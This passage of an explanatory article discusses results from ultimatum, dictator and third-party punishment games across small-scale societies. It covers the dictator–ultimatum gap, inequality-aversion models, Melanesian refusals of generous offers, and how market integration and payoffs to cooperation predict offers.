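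About two-thirds of third players paid to punish someone who gave nothing. Around 28% did so among the Tsimane and the Hadza, and over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli. The threat of punishment did not raise offers, which averaged 32% across all sites, compared with 37% in the dictator game. Barr and colleagues can explain this with a model in which players dislike unequal payoffs, since the third player already has money of his own.

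In every population, more people were willing to punish as offers fell from half the stake towards nothing, in both the ultimatum game and the third-party game. Joan Silk and others later found similarities across six societies in how third-party punishment develops among children aged 4 to 14 (ASU News, *A universal human psychological response*, 2020).

On this evidence, responders across populations are more likely to refuse smaller offers, but how often they refuse varies widely. In five populations, including the Tsimane and the Samburu, fewer than 15% of responders would refuse an offer of 10% of the stake, while in four others more than 60% would. The offer that would earn a proposer the most money was 10% of the stake in eight populations and 50% in two. Differences between population averages accounted for 34% of the variation in responders' minimum acceptable offers. Adding age,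 sex, education, household size, income and wealth raised this to about 42%, so these traits explain little that the population does not.

Henrich and colleagues also found that people gave more in the dictator game where third parties punished more. Across 12 populations, excluding students, the average dictator offer was about 2 points higher for every 10-point increase in the average minimum offer that third parties would leave unpunished. The difference was about 3 points when they weighted the populations by sample size and controlled for continent. This fits a theory in which punishment and a norm of giving evolve together, because punishment protects the norm from people who would otherwise exploit it.

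The link between punishment and giving is not strong. When Barr and colleagues plotted average fining thresholds against average dictator offers, including the students, the relationship fell just short of significance even at the lenient 10% level. It became significant only when they left out the Gusii and the Maragoli, the two groups that punished most. Refusals in the ultimatum game were hardly linked to giving, which Henrich and colleagues put down to revenge. And a correlation among a dozen societies cannot show whether punishment encourages giving or whether people used to sharing are quicker to punish those who don't.

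The Psychologist reported a different doubt from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. He was wary of reading too much into anonymous games because our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew everyone else. If so, people had little chance to evolve a response to unfair strangers, and their behaviour in the game may come from habits formed with people they know.

### A Tsimane proposer and a Gusii responder

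The averages suggest what might happen if people from two of these societies played each other. If a Tsimane proposer made the average Tsimane offer, 27 out of 100, to a Gusii responder with the average Gusii threshold of 38, the responder would refuse and neither would get anything. If a Gusii proposer instead made the average Gusii offer of 40 to a Tsimane responder who would accept 7, the responder would accept and the proposer would keep 60. The proposer could probably have offered 20 and kept 80.

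Players chose offers and thresholds in steps of 10, so no single player offered 27 or had a threshold of 38. But Gusii thresholds varied little around their average of 38, so most must have been 40. Most Gusii would therefore have refused the 20 or 30 that a typical Tsimane proposer might offer. A Gusii third player would probably have paid to punish such an offer too, since on average they punished offers below 41%, compared with 4% for the Tsimane.

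No experiment paired a Tsimane proposer with a Gusii responder. Players knew that their partner came from their own village, workplace or town, so 38 is the threshold a Gusii responder would apply to a neighbour. He might forgive a low offer from a Bolivian stranger because customs differ, or he might resent it more. The Tsimane proposer might also offer more to someone he knew nothing about. Still, the averages would not be this far apart if the two groups shared a fairness convention, because an ordinary offer from either group would then satisfy an ordinary responder from the other.

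We also can't tell from the averages why Gusii proposers offer 40. They may think it is the proper share, or they may know that their neighbours would reject an offer of 30.

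## Do proposers give out of fairness or fear of refusal?

One way to separate fairness from fear of refusal is to compare a group's offers in the two games. Gusii proposers offered 40% of the stake in the ultimatum game and 33% in the dictator game. Researchers often attribute this seven-point difference, called the dictator–ultimatum gap, to fear of refusal, and treat the remaining 33% as what proposers would give voluntarily.

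### What the subtraction assumes

This reading holds only if players see the right to refuse as the only difference between the two games. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* cites earlier work suggesting that some players may see the dictator game as charity and the ultimatum game as a contest, and so give more as dictators. Where that happens, the difference in offers reflects both fear of refusal and a change in what players think is appropriate.

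Subtracting the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer also treats fairness and fear as two amounts that add up to the ultimatum offer, but a sense of fairness can hide fear of refusal. Suppose a proposer thinks half is the proper share and also believes that responders will refuse anything less. She offers 50 in both games, so her gap is 0. Another proposer gives 10 in the dictator game but offers 40 in the ultimatum game because he expects responders to refuse less. His gap is 30, though the two may be equally sure that a low offer would be refused. A small gap therefore means that fear added little to what proposers would have given anyway, though they may still have expected low offers to be refused.

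Playing one game must also not affect how people play the other. That is doubtful in the second round, where the dictator game came first.

### The gaps in the two rounds

These are the gaps for the three first-round groups that played both games and for seven of the second-round populations, as percentages of the stake:

| Group | Round | Mean dictator offer | Mean ultimatum offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
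| Orma | First | 31 | 44 | +13 |
| Hadza | First | 20 | 33 | +13 |
| Tsimane | First | 32 | 37 | +5 |
| Sursurunga | Second | 41 | 51 | +10 |
| Emory students | Second | 32 | 41 | +9 |
| Gusii | Second | 33 | 40 | +7 |
| Tsimane | Second | 26 | 27 | +1 |
| Hadza | Second | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Samburu | Second | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Maragoli | Second | 35 | 25 | −10 |

In the first round, dictator offers were 70% of ultimatum offers among the Orma, 60% among the Hadza and 86% among the Tsimane. Fear of refusal therefore explains 14% to 40% of these groups' ultimatum offers. Henrich and colleagues add that few or no dictators in these groups gave nothing, though that is the most common choice among students.

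Most gaps between the two games were smaller in the second round. Across all 15 populations, the mean offer rose from 37% in the dictator game to 39% in the ultimatum game. Barr and colleagues compared each proposer's two offers and found that nearly all of the rise came from people who had given 0 or 10% as dictators, whose average offer rose from about 6% to about 29%. Those who had given 20% or more hardly changed their offers. So the threat of refusal seems to raise offers mainly among people who would otherwise give almost nothing. Some of their 23-point rise probably isn't due to fear, though, because people selected for an unusually low first offer tend to make a more typical one the second time.

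If the gap measures fear of refusal, it should be larger where responders refuse more, that is, in populations with higher minimum acceptable offers. The averages for the 15 populations show only a weak link, with a correlation of about 0.2. Leaving out the Maragoli raises it to about 0.55, but they are an obvious choice to exclude only because they don't fit the pattern.

The Hadza are hard to explain on this reading. The gap between their average ultimatum and dictator offers fell from 13 points to 0, though their responders still refused often. In the second round, 35% of all possible Hadza pairings would have ended in refusal, so proposers had good reason to offer more than they gave as dictators.

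The difference between the two rounds may partly reflect who played. Marlowe (2004), in *What Explains Hadza Food Sharing?*, found that the Hadza gave less in smaller camps than in larger ones. In his first-round ultimatum game, in 1998, proposers offered 40% in the big camp and 27% in the small ones. The small-camp figure is close to the 26% offered in 2002, so a different mix of camps could account for much of the fall in ultimatum offers. Chance could account for some of the rest. With 31 proposers in 2002 and offers that varied a good deal, the margin of error is about nine points on the dictator mean and six on the ultimatum mean. Marlowe regards the two sets of results as largely consistent.

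The mean Hadza offer was 26% in both games, but individual offers changed. The standard deviation fell from 25 points in the dictator game to 17 in the ultimatum game. Since the same people played both, some must have raised their offers and others cut them. The threat of refusal may well have pushed up the lowest offers, while the most generous dictators may have given less because they thought a partner who could refuse needed less looking after.

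Fear of refusal can't explain a negative gap, because it gives a proposer no reason to offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The Maragoli who cut their offers were relatively poor and had made relatively high offers as dictators. Barr and colleagues suggest that they may have been making up for having given away too much a little earlier. If so, they judged badly. Samburu proposers, by contrast, lost little by offering five points less, because Samburu responders would accept 6%.

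### Offering more than they had to

A second test, which doesn't use the dictator game, checks whether proposers offered more than the responders' refusals required. It compares their offers with the income-maximising offer, which is the one that maximises the amount the proposer would keep multiplied by the share of responders who would accept.

All the Emory students refused an offer of 0 out of 100, and more than 40% refused 10, so a proposer who offered 10 would have earned less than 54 on average. About one in six refused 30, which left the proposer an average of 59. An offer of 40 earned 54 on average, and an offer of 50, which nobody refused, earned exactly 50. The income-maximising offer was therefore 30. Proposers offered 41 on average, but the difference cost them very little, and 90% of their offers were between 20 and 50, where earnings hardly vary.

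First-round proposers also tended to offer more than they needed to. Henrich and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times to see how easily chance could have produced the difference, and were confident that it was real in about half of the groups they could test. They could not make an estimate for the Aché, the Tsimane, the Quichua and the Kazakhs of Mongolia, whose responders refused nothing, or for the Au and the Gnau, who did not refuse low offers more often than high ones.

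A proposer who offers more than the income-maximising amount may be trying to reduce the risk of refusal rather than being generous. To test this, Henrich and colleagues assumed that a player values a sum of money *x* at *x* raised to some power, where a power of 1 means she doesn't mind risk and a lower power means she avoids it. They then calculated how low the power would have to be for each group's mean offer to be the best choice.

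The risk aversion needed to explain the offers was implausibly high for most groups. The Shona of Zimbabwe needed the least of the five groups with implausible values, yet a person with their implied attitude would be indifferent between four cents for certain and an even chance of $9 (a utility exponent of about 0.13). Nobody that averse to risk could farm for a living. The researchers also measured risk attitudes directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu by having them choose between gambles. People in both societies preferred risk, if anything, and their choices did not predict their offers.

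Uncertainty about the odds of refusal is a better explanation. Proposers don't see the refusal rates that researchers compile afterwards, and people tend to be cautious when they don't know the odds. Henrich and colleagues treated their 1,000 resampled estimates as the range of beliefs that an uncertain proposer might hold. In several groups, the mean offer was just above the offer that would maximise income under the most pessimistic of these beliefs: 26% against 25% for the Machiguenga, 34% against 33% for the Mapuche, and 43% against 40% for the Orma. Proposers behaved as if they had guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and gone slightly over it.

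This fits what Mapuche proposers said about their fear of refusal. But the match is poorer elsewhere, with 41% against 33% for the Sangu herders and 42% against 30% for the Achuar. Proposers who are pessimistic enough about refusals could justify almost any offer up to a half, so it is hard to refute this explanation from ultimatum offers alone. Henrich and colleagues also suggest that proposers may have been avoiding the awkwardness of a refusal, which could feel like an insult or start a quarrel, more than the loss of money.

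Dictator offers are harder to attribute to fear of refusal, because the recipient can't refuse. The Orma, Hadza and Tsimane still gave between 20% and 32% of the stake. So fear of refusal may explain why many ultimatum offers were above the income-maximising offer, but it can't fully explain why people gave.

### Same responders, different offers

Patton's games in Conambo provide another test of the fear explanation. He paired players at random, so the same offer would have maximised income for both Quichua and Achuar proposers. If they cared only about money and judged the odds of refusal correctly, they should all have made that offer, but the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%.

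Responders in Conambo refused two of 29 offers, including one of the six at or below 20%. A Quichua proposer who offered 25% kept 75% if his partner accepted, and an Achuar proposer who offered 43% kept 57%. Even if the 43% offer was certain to be accepted, the 25% offer earned more on average unless about a quarter or more of responders would refuse it. One refusal in six low offers suggests that fewer would have, but six offers are too few to be sure.

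The groups are small, but the difference between them is probably real. An 18-point gap between groups of 14 and 15 would be more than three standard errors wide if offers varied about as much as they did among the Machiguenga. The Achuar may have had a more generous idea of the proper share, or they may have expected more refusals from the same neighbours.

The 2005 table gives some support to the second explanation, fear of refusal. It attributes both refusals to Achuar responders, so an Achuar proposer who expected everybody to react like his own relatives would have had more reason to fear refusal than a Quichua proposer who did the same. The 2001 count attributes the refusals to Quichua responders instead, which would reverse this argument. Either way, what mattered was a norm or belief that the proposers brought with them.

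### Fair offers without refusals in Yasawa

The evidence for a norm is much stronger in Yasawa. Teci and Dalomo are two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, whose roughly 210 people grow yams and manioc, fish, and gather shellfish. Joseph and Natalie Henrich ran the second-round games there in 2003, and ran the same games with the Emory students. They recruited the students for the dictator and ultimatum games from a single dormitory so that they too would be playing within a community.

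Offers in the two places were similar. In the ultimatum game, Yasawans offered 39% on average and the students 41%. As dictators, Yasawans gave 35% and the students 32%. The most common Yasawan offer was half in both games, and 46% of Yasawan proposers chose it in the ultimatum game.

However, only 15% of Yasawan responders would refuse an offer of 10, and over 70% would accept an offer of 0, although refusing it would have cost them nothing. Responders who cared only about their own money would be indifferent between accepting and refusing 0, so we might expect about half of them to refuse. Significantly fewer Yasawans did. Most seem to have preferred the proposer keeping the money to nobody getting it.

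Yasawan proposers had almost no reason to fear refusal. The income-maximising offer was 10, which would have earned 77 out of 100 on average, and even an offer of 0 would have earned 71. Only 11% of proposers offered 10 or 0. More than 45% offered half, giving up 27 compared with an offer of 10.

Henrich and Henrich consider whether self-interest could still explain the offers if proposers were unsure of the odds of refusal or disliked risk. Uncertainty should have affected the students more than the villagers, since few of the students had met before coming to university, while the villagers had known one another all their lives. Dislike of risk can't account for the many offers of 20, 30 and 40, because responders were about as likely to refuse these as an offer of 10. It could account for the offers of half only if proposers cared about the spread of their possible earnings nearly as much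 as about the average.

The Henriches asked a sample of the villagers who had played how much the proposer should give, using a Fijian expression for proper behaviour. All but two said half, including people who had offered less. When asked how they would feel about receiving 0, most said sad or angry. But several said they would have to accept it, and few of those who mentioned anger thought it would lead anyone to punish.

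This resembles the behavior of the Mapuche responders, who thought low offers unfair but took the money. In Yasawa, though, most proposers also offered much more than they needed to. Henrich and Henrich trace this combination to village life. They estimate that people in Teci and Dalomo take part in about 206 cooperative activities a year, from cleaning the village to planting the chief's yams. Someone who repeatedly fails to help gets a bad reputation, and others may then steal or burn his crops without anyone trying very hard to find out who did it. Serious cases go to the chief and the elders. Villagers therefore learn that sharing is right, but they don't learn to punish on their own judgement, and in an anonymous game they have neither gossip nor elders to guide them.

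In the same results, the Yasawans refused much less than the students did, which counts against a view related to Tooby's. On that view, people evolved in small groups and so can't help treating a single game as the start of a long relationship, in which refusing a low offer could bring better offers later. Villagers who deal only with familiar people should then refuse more than students who deal with strangers every day. But this argument doesn't generalise very far, because the Gusii, who also live by farming and some wage work in a settled community, refused far more than the students did.

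### Can one motive explain both offers and refusals?

Barr and colleagues tried to explain all the second-round results with a single motive, inequality aversion. They assume that player *i* gets the following satisfaction from a division among *n* players:

*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (α/*n*) · Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the player's own share, *x̄* is the average share, and the sum runs over all the players. The second term is the variance of the shares multiplied by α, which measures how much the player dislikes inequality. If α is 0, she cares only about her own share. With two players, the formula becomes *u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (α/4)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², so doubling the difference between the shares quadruples the penalty.

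Squaring the difference lets the model predict gifts between nothing and half, which many real dictators make. In the best-known model of this kind, by Fehr and Schmidt, the penalty grows in proportion to the difference, so a dictator should give either nothing or exactly half.

Set the stake at 1, and let a dictator give *y* and keep 1 − *y*. Her satisfaction is 1 − *y* − (α/4)(1 − 2*y*)². Giving slightly more costs her one unit of money for each unit given, and reduces the penalty at a rate of α(1 − 2*y*). She stops where the two are equal, which gives

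*y* = 1/2 − 1/(2α)

for α of 1 or more. If α is less than 1, she gives nothing. However large α becomes, she never gives more than half.

An ultimatum responder gets 0 if he refuses, so he accepts any offer that gives him a satisfaction of at least 0, meaning *y* ≥ (α/4)(1 − 2*y*)². Solving for *y* gives a lower and an upper limit:

1/2 + (1 − √(1 + 2α))/(2α) and 1/2 + (1 + √(1 + 2α))/(2α)

The upper limit matters only when α is above 4. Below that, it is higher than the whole stake.

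When α = 5, a dictator gives 1/2 − 1/10, or 40%. A responder with the same α accepts anything from about 27% to 93%. In a game with steps of 10, he refuses 20 because the 20 he would gain doesn't make up for seeing the other player get 80. He also refuses 100 because he dislikes inequality even when it is in his favour. The ultimatum proposer would give 40 as a dictator and knows the responder will accept it, so she offers 40 in both games and the gap is 0.

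The model therefore allows a gap only when α is below 1.5. People with so little dislike of inequality would give less than a sixth of the stake as dictators, and as proposers they would raise their offers to the responder's minimum. The gap is largest, about 13 points, when α is 1. The model fits the finding that only the least generous dictators raised their offers, but those players went up to 29% on average, far above the model's maximum of 17% for them. They may have been unsure how much their partners disliked inequality, whereas the model assumes that everyone has the same α and knows it.

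The model predicts offers well. Mean ultimatum offers rose almost one for one with mean dictator offers across the 15 populations. The model also predicts the lower offers in the third-party punishment game, because a difference between two people adds less to the variance when it is averaged over three. From the mean dictator offer, the formula gives just over 30% in that game, close to the actual 32%. As the model also predicts, responders refused very generous offers mostly in populations where dictators gave a lot.

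The model does badly on minimum acceptable offers. If we treat each population's mean dictator offer as that of one typical person, it gives a value of α, and α gives the minimum that the same person should accept as a responder:

| Group | Mean dictator offer | Implied α | Predicted minimum acceptable offer | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory students | 32% | 2.8 | 22% | 21% |
| Hadza | 26% | 2.1 | 19% | 25% |
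| Gusii | 33% | 2.9 | 22% | 38% |
| Tsimane | 26% | 2.1 | 19% | 7% |
| Yasawans | 35% | 3.3 | 23% | 6% |
| Samburu | 40% | 5.0 | 27% | 6% |
| Sanquianga | 47% | 16.7 | 35% | 12% |

The students fit the model almost perfectly, but most of the other populations do not, and Barr and colleagues found no apparent relationship between dictator offers and minimum acceptable offers across the populations. Their statistical test rejects the model's prediction only for the Gusii, the Tsimane and the Isanga, a Tanzanian farming village. The test must be lenient, because it passes the Samburu, who accepted offers as low as 6% when the model predicts a minimum of 27%. *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) also reports that giving and refusing do not go together, since people in smaller societies gave less in the dictator game but were no less ready to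 refuse offers in the ultimatum game.

The Yasawans contradict the inequality-aversion model most directly. Anyone with an α above 0 should refuse an offer of 0, because accepting it brings no money and leaves the inequality unchanged, but most Yasawans accepted. Henrich and Henrich point out that the model could fit only if Yasawans strongly disliked having more than others and didn't mind having less. Among students, the dislike of having less is usually stronger.

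Other predictions failed too. No proposer should offer more than half, yet 7% of ultimatum offers and 10% of dictator offers did. Nobody should refuse half, but 16% of Hadza and 28% of Sursurunga responders did. Proposers should never make an offer that their partner refuses, but refusals occurred in 14% of all possible pairings.

Barr and colleagues conclude that inequality aversion is the main motive, and they add a taste for or against vengeance to explain the minimum acceptable offers. On this account, the Gusii have a taste for vengeance and most other societies are averse to it. This is plausible, but it means that inequality aversion alone doesn't explain both offers and refusals. The remaining evidence for it is that people who give more in one game also give more in another, and a norm of giving a certain share would produce the same result. The norm seems the simpler explanation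 for a Yasawan who says that half is proper and then offers half.

The agreement between the games is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some ultimatum proposers may have repeated the dictator offer they had just made. Henrich and Henrich found correlations between a player's two offers of 0.51 in Yasawa and 0.42 at Emory, which they treat as upper limits for this reason. Repetition would shrink the gap between the games, which fits its narrowing from the first round to the second among the Hadza and the Tsimane. In Missouri, where different people played the two games, the gap was still only one point, but just 15 people played the dictator game.

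The amount a dictator gives can change with the rules of the game, so we can't safely treat it as a fixed amount of generosity to subtract from an ultimatum offer. When Stibbard Hawkes and colleagues let Hadza players take from their partners as well as give to them, the results changed dramatically, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*.

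## Why do some Melanesian responders refuse generous offers?

In two villages in Papua New Guinea, part of the south-west Pacific region called Melanesia, responders refused hyper-fair offers, meaning those above half, about as often as low ones. This would not happen if responders refused offers only to punish selfish proposers. A responder who turns down 80 out of 100 gives up a large sum and takes the other 20 away from a generous proposer.

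### The Au and the Gnau

Tracer (2004), in *Market Integration, Reciprocity and Fairness in Rural Papua New Guinea*, tested whether contact with a cash economy changes how people bargain. In June and July 1998 he ran the ultimatum game in Anguganak, where people speak Au, and in nearby Bogasip, where they speak Gnau. The two villages have similar cultures, and people in both live by foraging and gardening and have an elaborate system of exchange. But people in Anguganak had more schooling and more contact with the cash economy.

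The Au offered 43% of the stake on average and the Gnau 38%. This difference is consistent with dealing in cash making people offer more, but a five-point gap between 30 Au proposers and 25 Gnau proposers could easily be due to chance. Tracer found some indication that markets mattered. He gives equal weight to local beliefs about generosity and debt, and to people's unfamiliarity with impersonal transactions.

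Au responders refused 8 of 30 offers, and Gnau responders refused 10 of 25. Only four of the 18 refused offers were 20% of the stake or less, and some were more than half.

### The Sursurunga

The organisers of the second round included the Sursurunga of New Ireland, an island north-east of the New Guinea mainland, to see whether this result would recur. About 4,000 people speak Sursurunga, and most live by gardening in villages along the east coast. The anthropologist Alexander Bolyanatz ran dictator and ultimatum games there in 2003, with a stake of ten kina, and describes them in *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*.

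The Sursurunga made the highest mean ultimatum offer of the second round, 51%, and a third of their proposers offered more than half, the largest proportion in any population. But their responders were the least willing to take generous offers. The highest share they would accept averaged 83%, compared with 93% among the Au. Eight of the 29 Sursurunga responders refused an offer of half, which no Au responder did.

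Some people outside Melanesia also refuse generous offers. The mean maximum acceptable offer was 88% among wage workers in Accra and among the Sanquianga, who fish on the coast of Colombia, so both groups were less willing than the Au to accept very generous offers. It was between 95% and 98% in five other populations, including the Samburu herders of Kenya. Of the 14 populations in which researchers asked about every possible offer, only the Hadza, the Tsimane, the Gusii, the Maragoli and the Emory students accepted all the generous ones.

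### Gifts that create debts

The best-known explanation is that a large gift puts the receiver in debt. According to Science News' *A Fair Share of the Pie*, the Au and the Gnau often give neighbours food and other things to strengthen alliances, and can later call in these debts, for example when food runs low or they need fighters. According to Tracer, responders feared taking on such a debt by accepting a large offer.

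A large gift can also lower the receiver's standing. Bolyanatz draws on the psychological anthropologist Alan Fiske, who uses the term "equality matching" for relationships in which people keep their exchanges in balance. In such a relationship, giving too little looks mean and giving too much looks like an attempt to demean the receiver. When a Sursurunga man repays a gift of pork, he measures a piece of the same size, often with the rib of a palm frond that he kept from the original gift. People told Bolyanatz that a larger piece would make the receiver uncomfortable.

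The Sursurunga have a feast, the *gomgom*, at which people use generosity to put pressure on an opponent. In a case from 1998, a woman quarrelled with her husband's family after he borrowed her flip-flops to gather shellfish, and she swung a bush knife half-heartedly at her mother-in-law. The mother-in-law later killed three pigs and invited the whole village. If the younger woman ate the food, she would have to end the feud, because nobody there can accept a gift and return ill will. Staying away would have shown everyone that she had rejected peace, and she chose to attend.

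These customs could explain why someone would distrust a generous offer, but only if responders doubted that the game was really anonymous or reacted out of habit to any large gift. The players in the experiment were anonymous, and a proposer who doesn't know who received the money cannot ask for it back, call for help in a fight or humiliate the recipient.

Proposers' behaviour doesn't fit the idea of hostile giving very well either. Bolyanatz suggests that Sursurunga proposers seldom made hyper-fair offers partly because they didn't want to attack a stranger, but a third of them made such offers in the ultimatum game. He also quotes five dictators who gave more than half. One wanted to help, one wanted to be generous, one had made a mistake, and one said that you can't give someone too little. Only the fifth, who said that you have to give more than other people do, sounds at all competitive.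 In the third-party punishment game, Barr and colleagues found that people in all the populations rarely paid to fine someone who had given more than half, so onlookers, at least, do not seem to have treated a large gift as an offence.

### Shame, pity and unequal shares

Bolyanatz asked Sursurunga responders how they would have felt if the other player had offered all ten kina. Of the ten answers he prints, eight mention pity or concern for the other player, or that player being left with nothing, and five mention shame or embarrassment. None mentions owing anything. These answers fit a dislike of unequal shares better than a fear of debt.

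Shame explains these refusals better than pity for the proposer, because refusing is the responder's only way to avoid having far more than a neighbour. The Sursurunga word for this shame, *rumrum*, means an anxiety about what other people might think or say. Someone who only felt sorry for the proposer would have no reason to refuse, because refusing never leaves the proposer better off. A proposer who offers everything ends up with nothing either way, and one who offers eight of ten kina loses the other two if the responder refuses.

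Inequality aversion predicts such refusals without any reference to gifts. In the model that Barr and colleagues use, a dictator who gives 41%, the Sursurunga average, must have an α, or dislike of inequality, of about 5.6. The formulas for a responder's lower and upper limits then give

1/2 + 0.09 × (1 − 3.48) ≈ 0.28 and 1/2 + 0.09 × (1 + 3.48) ≈ 0.90

so the typical Sursurunga responder should accept offers between about 28% and 90%. In steps of 10, she refuses 20 and 100 but accepts everything from 30 to 90. She only just accepts 90, because the penalty for inequality uses up almost all of what she gains.

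The same calculation for other populations gives these ranges, as percentages of the stake:

| Group | Mean dictator offer | Predicted range of acceptable offers | Measured mean minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sursurunga | 41 | 28 to 90 | 37 and 83 |
| Au | 41 | 28 to 90 | 20 and 93 |
| Accra | 42 | 29 to 87 | 13 and 88 |
| Samburu | 40 | 27 to 93 | 6 and 97 |
| Sanquianga | 47 | 35 to 71 | 12 and 88 |
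| Emory students | 32 | 22 to 100 | 21 and 100 |

The measured range of acceptable offers for the Sursurunga is narrower than the model predicts, with a higher minimum and a lower maximum. Much of the difference in the minimum comes from the four responders who would accept nothing but the whole stake. Without them, the mean minimum acceptable offer falls from 37% to about 27%, almost exactly the predicted figure. But the mean maximum also falls, to about 80%, further from the prediction.

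Overall, the model predicts maximum acceptable offers much better than minimum ones. Its maximum is almost exactly right for Accra and only a few points off for the Au and the Samburu, though it predicts that the Sanquianga would refuse generous offers far more often than they did. Barr and colleagues could not reject its prediction for the maximum in any population. But most of the measured maximums lie between 88% and 100%, so a model that predicted no refusals of generous offers would also be close for most groups.

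### Confusion, suspicion and the strategy method

Some responders may have misunderstood the game, and the eight Sursurunga who refused half are the most likely to have done so. Bolyanatz interviewed them afterwards. One man said he had misunderstood, and one woman said she wanted more than half but had accepted only smaller offers. Two others had accepted only offers above half. One of them wanted the larger share. The other said the proposer was entitled to slightly more than half, which is a reason to accept 40, although this responder had refused it.

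The remaining four, who were close relatives, gave almost the same explanation, which was that they wanted all or nothing. Two of them thought this would earn them the most money, so they had probably not understood the game, although they had passed the test. Bolyanatz describes the four as somewhat on the margins of village life, and the only man among them as a well-known hothead. Barr and colleagues suggest the four may have wanted a reputation as ruthless bargainers, which would have required them to tell their neighbours afterwards what they had done. None of the four refused money because the offer was too generous.

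Confusion explains these eight better than it explains the refusals of hyper-fair offers. The number of extra examples that Sursurunga responders needed before they passed the test was almost unrelated to their minimum acceptable offers. Those who refused an offer of half needed about as many examples as those who accepted it and, if anything, had slightly more education. In addition, the people who gave answers about shame understood that the proposer would be left with nothing.

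Suspicion is harder to rule out, especially among the Au and the Gnau. Tracer told Science News that some responders may not have believed the windfall was real. People who rarely deal with strangers had little reason to trust an anonymous donor, and a very large offer might well have seemed the least believable. But suspicion would not lead anyone to refuse a small offer, so it can explain only the refusals of large ones.

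The strategy method may also have produced some of the refusals, because responders had to decide about offers they hardly expected to see. Refusing an offer of 100 risked little money when the offer was so unlikely. Some people may have felt that a series of 11 questions called for a "no" near the end. The strategy method can't explain the first-round refusals, though, because Tracer presented each responder with a single real offer. There is no such check for Accra or the Sanquianga, so the evidence that people refuse generous offers is stronger in Papua New Guinea than elsewhere, even though the measured maximums are similar.

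### What would separate the explanations

Checking whether people who refuse very high offers also refuse very low ones would help separate inequality aversion from fear of debt, and it needs no new experiment. In the inequality-aversion model, only someone with an α above 4 refuses an offer of 100, and anyone with an α that high also refuses every offer below 25. Offers of 10 and 90 leave the same gap between the players, but 90 pays the responder nine times as much. Someone who refuses 90 because of the gap should therefore also refuse 10, unless she minds being ahead much more than being behind. But someone who fears debt can accept 10, because such a small gift creates hardly any obligation.

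So we should check whether the people who refused very generous offers also refused very small ones. In Accra and the Sanquianga, the average minimum acceptable offer was 12% or 13%, which suggests that many did not. But the people who refused large offers may be the same few who insisted on a decent minimum, and averages can't rule that out. The second-round researchers recorded each responder's answers to all 11 offers, which is enough data to check, but Barr and colleagues compared only population averages.

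A second test would set the division by rolling a die instead of letting the proposer choose it. Accepting 90 would then create no debt to the proposer and give him no standing over the responder, so refusals that came from fear of gifts should disappear, while those that came from a dislike of unequal shares should remain. The second round did not include this version, so we can't tell whether responders object to the gap in payoffs or to being given too much.

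Bolyanatz ran the dictator and ultimatum games a second time with betel nut, an everyday item of exchange in the region, and compared the results with those of the cash games in a separate 2010 paper. Betel nut probably makes the game feel more like ordinary gift-giving. But it may remind players of both the duty to repay and the custom of equal sharing, so a difference between the two versions would not show which of these norms makes people refuse.

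For now, a norm of equal sharing seems the best explanation for the Sursurunga. It fits their most common offer, which was half in every game, their discomfort at the thought of taking everything, and an exact return of pork. Debt and suspicion remain plausible for the Au and the Gnau, whose exchange customs Tracer knew firsthand, but we cannot determine from the refusals alone which of the two caused them.

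### Two limits instead of one

Researchers often summarise a responder's sense of fairness by the lowest offer they would accept. Au responders and Emory students were similar by this measure, with mean minimums of 20% and 21%. But some Au rejected generous offers, while every student accepted them all, so describing the Au requires an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Average limits on acceptable offers can be misleading. Five Sursurunga responders would have accepted an offer of 0, and four would have accepted only 100, so the mean minimum of 37% describes neither group. Bolyanatz reports that some of those willing to accept anything said the money was the other person's business. The villagers largely agreed that half was the proper division but disagreed about what a responder should do when someone offered less or more.

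The gap in the evidence is largest for rural Missouri, where responders stated only their minimum acceptable offer and were not asked whether they would refuse high ones. Missouri dictators gave 47% on average, the same as the Sanquianga, so the inequality-aversion model predicts that a typical responder there would refuse any offer above about 71%.

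## Do markets, religion or community size explain the differences?

Gift exchange may explain how the Sursurunga played, but it can't explain why mean offers differed so much across all the societies. Before the fieldwork, the organisers of the first round hypothesised that how people make a living, and whom they have to deal with to do it, shapes their idea of fairness. Henrich and colleagues tested this by comparing each society's mean ultimatum offer with its economy.

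### Ranking the societies

The team had no common statistics on trade or cooperation for 15 remote societies, so the fieldworkers ranked the societies themselves. They first discussed what each quality meant, then stood in a line. Each compared the society they had studied with those of the people on either side, and they changed places where necessary until nobody needed to move.

The societies were ranked by market integration, meaning how often people buy, sell and work for wages. The Hadza came near the bottom because their lives would change little if markets disappeared. The Orma came near the top because they often trade livestock and take paid work. The societies were also ranked by payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the close family. Machiguenga and Tsimane families produce nearly everything for themselves, so they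 ranked lowest. Lamalera ranked highest because hunting whales takes large crews of unrelated men.

Henrich and colleagues also ranked the societies by anonymity (how often people deal with strangers), privacy, political complexity and settlement size. Market integration correlated strongly with anonymity (0.93), political complexity (0.91) and settlement size (0.73). They therefore averaged the ranks for market integration, political complexity and settlement size into one index called aggregate market integration. They kept payoffs to cooperation separate because these had almost no correlation with market integration (0.04).

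### What the ranks predicted

The researchers then ran a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. As a percentage of the stake, the result was

mean offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × aggregate market integration

Both weights were statistically significant. Henrich and colleagues also standardised them so that they can be compared directly, which gave 0.53 for payoffs to cooperation and 0.45 for market integration. A society one standard deviation higher on either measure offered about half a standard deviation more, or roughly four points. Together, the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation between group means (adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors).

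The formula predicts some groups much better than others:

| Group | Payoffs to cooperation | Aggregate market integration | Predicted mean offer | Actual mean offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Torguud (herders, Mongolia) | 2 | 9 | 41% | 35% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
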